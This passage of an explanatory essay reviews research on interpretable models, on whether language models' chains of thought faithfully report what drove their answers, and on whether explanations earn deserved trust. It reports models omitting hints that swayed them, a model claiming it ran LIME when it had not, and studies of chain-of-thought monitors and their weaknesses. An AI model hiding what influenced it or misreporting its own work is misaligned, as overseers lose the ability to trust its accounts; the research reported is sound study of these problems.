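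The strongest evidence against Rudin comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected from more than 1,000. Combining many tuned versions of a model generally gave the best results, but it also makes the model harder to interpret. In a TabArena leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), an untuned linear model won only 11 per cent of its comparisons with other methods. A tuned combination of linear models did only as well as an untuned random forest, an older black box. In the regression tasks, a large pretrained network won 98 per cent of its comparisons. However, win rates do not measure margins, so a model that always lost by a tiny amount would also come last. Linear models are also among the least flexible interpretable models.

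A lender therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy on its own data, and should try more than one kind of interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. Models designed to be especially short also took much longer to train.

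Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The evidence fits the milder proposal better, because that proposal requires no assumption about which kind of model will perform better.

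### When interpretable models are hard to read

An additive model is readable only if it has few enough parts. Dimitriadis and colleagues built one with a curve for every feature and a surface for every pair of features. With 20 features, that makes 20 curves and 190 surfaces, even after they merge the several versions of each that the model computes. They write that the full, unmerged set would not be very useful for interpretation. Leaving out the pairs would make the model easier to read, but they found that it also made the model less accurate.

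Rudin replies that a long model's decisions can still be explained briefly. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions. It can explain each refusal by showing the applicant one condition she met, which is a true reason and sufficient for the refusal. But as with the two missed payments in the earlier example, correcting that one condition may not get her the loan.

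Photographs, unlike tables, have no meaningful columns, so designers have to make image models readable another way. ProtoPNet, a network Rudin helped develop, learns patches of training photographs as prototypes, such as the throat of a sparrow. It finds the regions of a new photograph most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. It can then show the user that the throat in the new photograph looks like the one in the training photograph. Unlike a saliency map, this explanation describes a calculation that the network really performs.

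The network compares image patches as lists of numbers, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that two patches can have similar lists without looking alike to a person. *HIVE* (2021) asked people to rate the similarities. For ProtoTree, a decision tree made of such comparisons, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the ratings and scores showed some agreement, but not enough to rule out chance. A 2025 review, *This looks like what?*, reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to bird parts that may look quite different to people, and calls the problem unresolved.

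Prototype explanations help people somewhat more when they illustrate each prototype with several images. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations were right 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while those who saw explanations from a related network that uses several images were right 62.1 per cent of the time.

Concept bottleneck models have two parts. The first scores concepts that people have named, such as "young", and the second predicts the answer from those scores. A user can read the scores and correct any that are wrong. But a score such as 0.83 can carry information beyond the named concept, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people in photographs as male or female and encodes the name of a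 basketball team in its score for "young". The user sees a believable score for youth and cannot tell that it also stands for basketball. Leakage doesn't directly affect accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it. Using only yes-or-no concepts reduces leakage but does not remove it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

Measures of leakage can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do, in one training run for each of four designs. The standard design scored 0.052 and the worst 0.108. The design whose concepts explain its answers least got the best score, 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

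### Do people use transparent models better?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. In the main design, some had a model with two features and others a model with eight, and in each case some saw the formula and others only its predictions. The two-feature formula was

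price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

A reader can find a flaw in the formula, which adds $350,000 for every extra bathroom, however small the flat. It values a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. One might expect people who could see the formula to be better at noticing this.

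In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001). But on ordinary flats they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Everyone would, on average, have done better by copying the model. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). There was no significant difference on a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the eight-feature formula made the least accurate estimates on ordinary flats.

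The second experiment repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the United States, and got similar results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The disadvantage returned in the fourth, except among people who also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the formula had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the flat itself. Such warnings are useful only if a person or another model can identify the unusual cases.

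The participants were amateurs doing one task, and professionals who use the same model for years may learn its weaknesses. The study also partly supports Rudin, because the researchers designed the three-bathroom flat by reading the formula, and they say the flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. Transparency helped the people who were looking for faults in the model, but not those who were pricing flats. A bank might do best to give its auditors the full rule and warn its loan officers when a case is unusual.

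### Large language models

Building models to be interpretable is not yet an option for large language models. Rudin's argument that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes relies on tables with meaningful columns, and she accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw inputs such as pixels and sound. A chatbot has to handle almost any text, and nobody has found a rule short enough to read that can do this. Sparse autoencoders label parts of a language model after training, so they are post-hoc explanations and need the same tests as other post-hoc methods. Designers could build a layer of named concepts into a language model, but the part that turns text into concepts would still be a black box, and the concept scores could leak information beyond the concepts they name.

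A bank can avoid some of the problem by not using the language model to make the final decision. The model could extract missed payments from an applicant's documents, and the bank could then decide using a readable score. An officer could check the payments against the documents and work out the score by hand. This doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as giving advice or summarising a patient's history, which have no final score to read. For those, the explanation users see is usually the model's own written account of its reasoning.

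## Do language models give true accounts of their own reasoning?

A language model can explain an answer after or before giving it. A bank might ask a chatbot whether to lend to an applicant and, if it recommends refusal, ask why. Or the bank might have the chatbot write out its reasoning first and then make a recommendation. The two explanations might have identical wording, but they support different claims.

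An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The explanation may accurately report what led to the answer, but nothing in how a model generates text guarantees this. A chain of thought is written before the answer, and each new word the model produces depends on the text so far. The chain of thought can therefore be part of how the model reaches its answer, like working on paper, and people often treat it as a record of the reasoning.

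*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer. In the first, the prompt shapes the chain of thought, which then shapes the answer. In the second, the prompt affects the answer directly, and the chain of thought looks plausible but plays no part. To find out which route a model took, researchers have to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, because reading it is not enough.

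Even a chain of thought that shapes the answer can omit something that influenced it. For example, a loan applicant's name might lead the model to write a gloomier assessment of her debts. The model then refuses the loan based on that assessment, which doesn't mention her name.

### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions by planting an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

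1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Suppose that 50 answers moved and 20 of the texts mention the hint, a rate of 40 per cent. Language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some of the 50 answers may have moved to the hinted option by chance. In those cases a text that doesn't mention the hint has left nothing out. To estimate how many there are, the tester can repeat the questions without the hint and count the answers that move to the same option anyway. If 10 do, and none of the 20 mentions came from such cases, then

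corrected rate = 20 / (50 − 10) = 50 per cent

With 25 chance moves, the corrected rate would be 80 per cent. A test that ignores chance can therefore make a model's accounts look much less complete than they are.

Turpin and others used an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young summarises it, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought (CoT) did not mention them. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this refutes the simple picture in which the question determines the chain of thought, which then determines the answer. It also points out that the evidence was observational, because Turpin and others compared similar cases without altering the chains of thought.

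Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chen and others at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 with six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct final answers improved the rate only modestly before it levelled off. METR, which evaluates AI models, notes in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that Anthropic tried to correct for guessing, but that the correction may not be right in all cases.

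Young ran a much larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the rate. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

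DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the two tests, and that he used a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. He also counts an answer as moved if it reached the hinted option by chance, which would tend to lower his rates.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its chains of thought acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single acknowledgement rate for a model is therefore weak evidence of how often its text would reveal some other kind of influence.

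### What counts as a mention

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applies three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent of them. Passing the remaining cases to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged all the cases independently and found acknowledgements in 69.7 per cent, the figure given above.

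| What the hint claims | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is large for the professor hint because a chain of thought can mention a hint without relying on it. It might mention that a professor favours C and include a plan to solve the problem independently, then arrive at C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to check whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer. In 883 of the professor cases, only the phrase search found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet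 4 did.

The choice of scorer also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under one scorer and seventh under the other. Young compared the scorers with one another but not with human readers, so the results cannot show which is more accurate. The stricter standard is more useful to a refused applicant, because she cannot learn from a passing mention of her postcode that it was the reason for the refusal.

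Users often see only a model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the final answer in 0.5 per cent. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

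This search is crude because its word lists include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in any long discussion of an exam question, and the reasoning texts are much longer than the answers. The true gap may be smaller, but word choice alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's. A bank that keeps only a chatbot's final recommendation could be discarding the more informative text.

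### Altering the written steps

The hint test shows what a chain of thought omits, but not whether the answer depends on the steps it includes. To test this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the answer depends on that step, the error should carry through to the new answer.

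With Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9 per cent on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent respectively, so the written steps seemed to matter more on tasks the model found harder.

The first comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had changed numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the other two sets. They therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements in the school maths problems carried through only 6.5 per cent of the time, while changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic carried through 64.5 per cent of the time. Task difficulty explained far more of the variation than error type. A second small model showed the same pattern.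 A third, which had learned from a reasoning model, carried fewer errors through overall and showed less difference between easy and hard tasks.

The figure for the hardest tasks may be too high. Two human annotators checked one batch of errors from those tasks that had been labelled as carried through from a corrupted step. They relabelled 40 per cent of them, judging that the model had ignored that step.

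A correct answer after a corrupted step may still depend on the chain of thought, because the model went on writing and may have redone the calculation in its new steps and relied on those. In some cases the new text included an explicit correction of the error, which could only happen if the earlier text had some effect. The test therefore probably understates how often an answer depends on some part of the chain of thought. Jia and Mu also say that they measured only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

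### Counterfactual tests

An explanation written after the answer needs a different test, because altering it cannot change the answer. In a counterfactual test, which applies the usual check for faithfulness, the tester changes the features the explanation calls decisive, such as the applicant's debts, and asks the model again. If lowering the debts does not reverse a refusal, they may still have contributed to it, like the two missed payments in the earlier bank example.

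Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, let the model choose the change. A model first classified a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. It then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own classification would flip. Finally, the researchers gave the edited text back to the same model and calculated

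flip rate = edits that changed the model's classification / all edits

The study tested ten models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. The flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. The larger models also made more of their edits in text that human annotators had marked as evidence.

Kalyvas and colleagues interpret this as larger models giving more faithful explanations of themselves, but a simpler explanation may be that larger models are better at editing text. A model that is good at turning a positive review into a negative one will change the answer of any competent classifier, including itself, without any special access to its own workings. Separating skill from self-knowledge would require checking whether a model's edits change its own answers more often than they change the answers of another model that is equally good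 at the task.

The comparison of prompts is less open to this objection, because the model and the task stayed the same. One prompt told the model to identify the key reasons for its classification and then edit those parts of the text. With this prompt, the edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked, but they flipped the classification less often. Asking for reasons therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

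### Self-explanations against post-hoc methods

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' explanations of their own answers with those produced by the post-hoc methods described in earlier sections. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same thing, such as two entries for one customer in different databases. The study tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model had to say whether the records matched, score the importance of each field or word, and propose a change that would reverse its answer.

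The researchers tested the importance scores by deleting the highest-ranked features, from the top 10 per cent up to the top 90 per cent, and measuring how far the model's performance fell. They summarised the result as the area under the performance curve, where lower is better. For whole fields, the models' own explanations scored 0.15 to 0.32, while the post-hoc methods scored below 0.1. The changes the models proposed reversed their answers 63 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for the post-hoc methods.

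The models' explanations were also unstable. Teofili and colleagues used three differently designed prompts to ask for them and measured the correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The researchers also ranked fields by averaging a model's scores for single words, and this ranking often had almost no relation to the one the model gave directly.

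The post-hoc methods did better partly because of how they work. CERTA, for example, keeps copying values from another record until the model's answer changes, so its proposed changes reversed the answer every time. The language models had to propose a change without testing it. The deletion test also resembles the alterations that post-hoc methods use to compute their scores. Still, having tested the change is a real advantage for someone who wants to know what would change the answer.

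That advantage requires many queries to the language model, one for each trial. Teofili and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, Ellmer, which uses the model's own explanations to choose a few promising features and then tests only those. Its explanations were nearly as good as those of the full post-hoc methods. The abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of ten, but the results section reports a factor of ten to a hundred.

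With two of the three prompts, Claude's explanations scored far worse when its answer was wrong. But the deletion score is hard to interpret for wrong answers, because it tracks performance, and deleting the feature that caused a mistake may well improve performance. If the low scores do reflect worse explanations, that would be a serious weakness, since wrong answers most need explaining.

The researchers also asked each model for the formula behind its importance scores. ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME, with equations, but LIME requires many queries with altered inputs, and none had been made. Several of its replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama's descriptions changed from record to record. Claude's consistently described a simple rule, in which fields that differ between the records count against a match, and stated that it had not run LIME. That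 description is more believable, but it is also a self-explanation, and the experiment did not check whether the rule produced the scores.

### When an incomplete account is still informative

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) uses the earlier evidence to argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, although people increasingly rely on them in medicine and law. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought should not be called unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. That judgment assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out cleanly as a series of steps. A short text about a very large computation has to leave things out, so it can be incomplete without being false.

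The reply is right in general, but it offers little reassurance when an explanation omits the factor that decided the answer. An applicant who receives three true but minor reasons for her refusal is no better able to contest it than if she had received false ones.

METR more usefully distinguishes influences that need written steps from influences that don't. A model can act on a clue like "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. If the clue is a difficult puzzle, the model has to work it out, and the chain of thought is where it can do so. METR therefore expected that as clues became harder, models would rarely leave them out of the chain of thought.

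To test this, METR gave three models maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, together with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or computer code. For each clue, METR measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer when it could not write any steps.

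METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that models could not use without writing out their reasoning. It found three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned a clue, and it was unsure even about those.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, the text attributes a calculation to a dream and never mentions the clue, but still counts as faithful because it includes the calculation. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, METR also wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them, which may have made the texts more open.

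METR then tested whether a reader who didn't know about the clue could tell that a model had used one. It gave another language model the maths problem and the solver's text, but not the clue. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue, and about 99 per cent even when the clue plainly stated the answer. It wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs without a clue.

Such a detector is less useful when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones. The comparison may also have been too easy. The runs with clues used problems the model could not solve, while those without clues used problems it sometimes could, so the detector may have picked up signs of a failed attempt as well as signs of a clue.

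METR's evidence comes from 2025 models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

In lending, written reasoning is most informative about the parts of a decision that need working out. A model may have to write out the sums to establish that an applicant's debts exceed the bank's limit, and an officer can check them. But a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity could sway the recommendation without any written steps, as METR's simplest clues did. Those clues were still easy to detect, probably because the correct answer to a very hard maths problem stands out when it appears without proper working. A loan refusal does not stand out in that way, because most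 files contain some fact that would support one. To find out whether the name mattered, the bank would have to change it and rerun the same files enough times to rule out chance.

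## Is the trust that explanations create deserved?

People can respond to an explanation whether or not it is true, so tests of faithfulness cannot show how explanations affect trust. In experiments, explanations tend to raise the trust people report, but only slightly. Far fewer experiments can show whether the system deserved the extra trust.

### Measuring trust

Researchers usually ask people how much they trust a system. According to Visser and colleagues, the most common questionnaire is a checklist of 12 statements to rate, which Jian and others published in 2000. Five concern distrust, and researchers often reverse those scores and add everything into one total. A later analysis found that trust and distrust were related but separate, so the total can mislead. A loan officer who expects a credit model to be right but still watches it closely may get the same middling score as one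 who has no opinion. Many researchers write their own questions instead, sometimes only one, without testing whether the answers measure trust.

Other researchers observe what people do. A common measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's answer matches the system's. But an officer may agree with a refusal because she had already decided against the applicant. Under a stricter measure, she must choose, before seeing the model's answer, whether to rely on it or judge the file herself. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, calls trust measured this way "demonstrated trust" and distinguishes it from the "perceived trust" that people report.

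Neither kind of measurement shows whether trust is deserved. Miller therefore wants researchers to vary how good the system is, as in the earlier test for warranted trust. A bank could give some officers its normal credit model and others a copy with random errors added, and show explanations to half of each group. The officers would need something to lose, such as a bonus for good decisions. After some practice, each officer would choose whether to rely on the model for new files. If R is the share of files on which officers rely on it, the effect of the explanations on calibration is

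[R(good model, explained) − R(bad model, explained)] − [R(good model, unexplained) − R(bad model, unexplained)]

Suppose explanations raise officers' reliance on the good model from 60 to 80 per cent and on the bad one from 50 to 70 per cent. The gap between the two stays at 10 points, so the officers rely on both models more but are no better at distinguishing between them. A study that tested only the good model would have reported the 20-point rise as a success.

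Researchers can also use a single model and compare the cases it gets right with those it gets wrong. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), whose method Miller describes, calculate

trust score = I(person's answers, model's answers) / I(person's answers, correct answers)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one set of answers reveals about another. They interpret a score above 1 as too much trust, a score below 1 as too little, and a score of 1 as perfect calibration.

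An officer can get a perfect score and still overrely heavily on the model. Suppose the model is right on 60 of 80 files, and the officer is also right on 60 and agrees with the model on 60. If approvals and refusals are evenly balanced throughout, her score is exactly 1. But these totals mean she accepted 50 of the model's 60 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. Reporting those two rates separately is more informative.

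Miller doubts that field studies can measure how explanations affect trust when researchers cannot vary the system's quality. A system in use gives both right and wrong answers, but researchers cannot always tell which are which. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Ratings against results

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's ratings of explanations predict how well those people use the explanations. Participants judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

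In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a stand-in for the decision the AI is meant to support. In the other, 65 people made the decision about the food themselves, with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone in these two groups saw both kinds of explanation, each for half of the questions.

The two tasks produced opposite preferences. In the prediction task, 58 per cent trusted the AI more when it showed photographs, and 62 per cent preferred that version. In the real task, 65 per cent trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 per cent preferred that version. But people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, they gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with lists and 63 per cent with photographs (p = 0.01). When the recommendation was right, the kind of explanation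 made no significant difference. Buçinca and her colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People in the prediction task had to study the explanations, and they found the lists more demanding. People in the real task could skip a demanding explanation and follow the recommendation. However, the prediction task gave participants the true fat content of each plate, so they did not need the AI's help to judge the food. This might also have affected their preferences.

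Predicting a model's output may still be a fair test of understanding, but this experiment gives good reason not to use it as a test of trust. Trust ratings from the real task were no better a guide. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.17 among 19 people who saw only recommendations, 3.44 with photographs and 3.68 with lists. A designer who chose the highest-rated explanation would have picked lists, with which people missed more errors.

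### The pooled evidence

Visser and colleagues list the outcomes of more than 50 studies of trust in AI. Reported trust rose in 23 of 41 results, and behaviour shifted towards more trust in 11 of 23. Most of the other results were mixed or showed no effect, and only four were negative. Among the studies that measured both reported trust and behaviour, eight found a rise in reported trust, but behaviour clearly changed in the same direction in only four of those eight.

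A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one. It also includes studies that varied the system's accuracy or how human it seemed, so some of the positive results show only that people trusted a more accurate system more, as they should. One of the more informative studies, by Wang and Yin (2022), recorded separately whether people followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong. Showing people which features mattered most made them slightly less likely to reject the model when it was right, but also slightly more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

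Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract but weak in the main text. If half of the participants in an experiment saw an explanation, a correlation of this size would mean that a randomly chosen person from that half would report more trust than one from the other half about 61 per cent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

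The studies' results varied widely, and about 78 per cent of that variation (the I² statistic) was beyond what chance in sampling would produce. The estimated variance of the true correlations was 0.009, which implies that they mostly lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations therefore hardly affect trust in some settings and have nearly twice the average effect in others. The average is also less certain than it looks, because Atf and Lewis give two different confidence intervals for it and 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews or observation, which are hard to compare with questionnaire scores.

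A more precise average would still not show whether the trust was deserved. Ideal explanations would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. If researchers tested them on equal numbers of each, these changes could cancel out and the correlation could be close to zero.

### Irrelevant information about a discriminatory model

The bar exam model that Correll and colleagues built predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It was right about 93.7 per cent of the candidates in the data, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right about 94.8 per cent.

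Each of the 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. The baseline group of 28 saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had supposedly developed the model. A second group of 27 also saw figures for the model's accuracy. The last group of 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. These short profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

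People with the fullest screen agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups (p = 0.0025). Their rate of wrongly following the model was 89.3 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent. They were also more satisfied with the explanation, and their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 at baseline (p = 0.012). The group that saw only the accuracy figures scored 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either score.

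The results on fairness were weaker. Participants rated the model on four questions, using a seven-point scale. On fairness towards different races, the baseline group's average rating was 3.9 and the other two groups' averages were both 4.8, a significant difference (p = 0.035). The groups did not differ significantly on gender bias, bias in general or ethics, but with fewer than 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects on those three questions. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

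The extra trust was undeserved because the model was equally bad in every group. But the experiment did not vary the model's quality, so it cannot show whether people would have trusted a good model more. The fullest screen added both charts and similar candidates, and either could have caused the increase. No group saw which features the model used, so the experiment had no relevant explanation for comparison.

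An earlier experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) did include that comparison, with 47 law students and a biased model for bail decisions. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants trusted the model almost ten times as much after misleading explanations as after truthful ones that exposed the bias. An explanation that exposes a model's flaws can therefore lower trust in it, but only if someone chooses to show that explanation.

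Correll's charts at least contained facts about the candidates, whereas a placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content. For example, a lender might write, "We refused your application because our system's analysis led to a refusal." Eiband and others tested such explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Visser and colleagues summarise the effect on reported trust as "positive (but not fully desired)".

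If empty explanations can raise trust, comparing an explanation with no explanation can't show whether the explanation's content made the difference. Buçinca and her colleagues found that trust rose when they added explanations, but the rise might have come from the photographs and ingredients, or just from the presence of something that looked like a reason. To separate the two, an experiment needs a placebo group that receives empty explanations.

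### False trust in language models' answers

Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, so the risk of undeserved trust seems especially high. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with an experiment that meets most of Miller's requirements. They gave high school graduates eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four wrong. Participants, who lacked the expertise to solve most of the problems themselves, judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

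Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different language model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. The researchers defined

false trust = wrong answers that people accepted / all answers that people accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Rated helpful |
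|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The researchers mention this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they had recruited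 every group from the same kind of people.

They also say that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments for and against the answer. Yet people who saw the full chain of thought did just as well as those who saw both sides. Both groups judged 60.4 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8 per cent for people who saw only the answer. People who saw both sides did accept wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 percentage points below that of the group without explanations. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this gap could be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

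False trust also depends on how often the system is wrong. Half of the answers here were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50 per cent. If the system were wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same person's false trust would be about 5 per cent. The two acceptance rates are therefore easier to compare across studies.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying than the false-trust figures. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often to the one-sided argument, which could not record how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer because a different model wrote it afterwards. The chain of thought, the only text DeepSeek-R1 produced while working towards its answer, got the fewest yeses. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and others (2024), in which people who saw a single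 explanation rated unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than genuine ones.

### Should explanations aim to be plausible?

Many researchers treat plausibility as a goal. They usually measure it by comparing the features an explanation highlights with the features people have marked as important. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin and colleagues argue against treating plausibility as a goal. They cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a numerical evaluation used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

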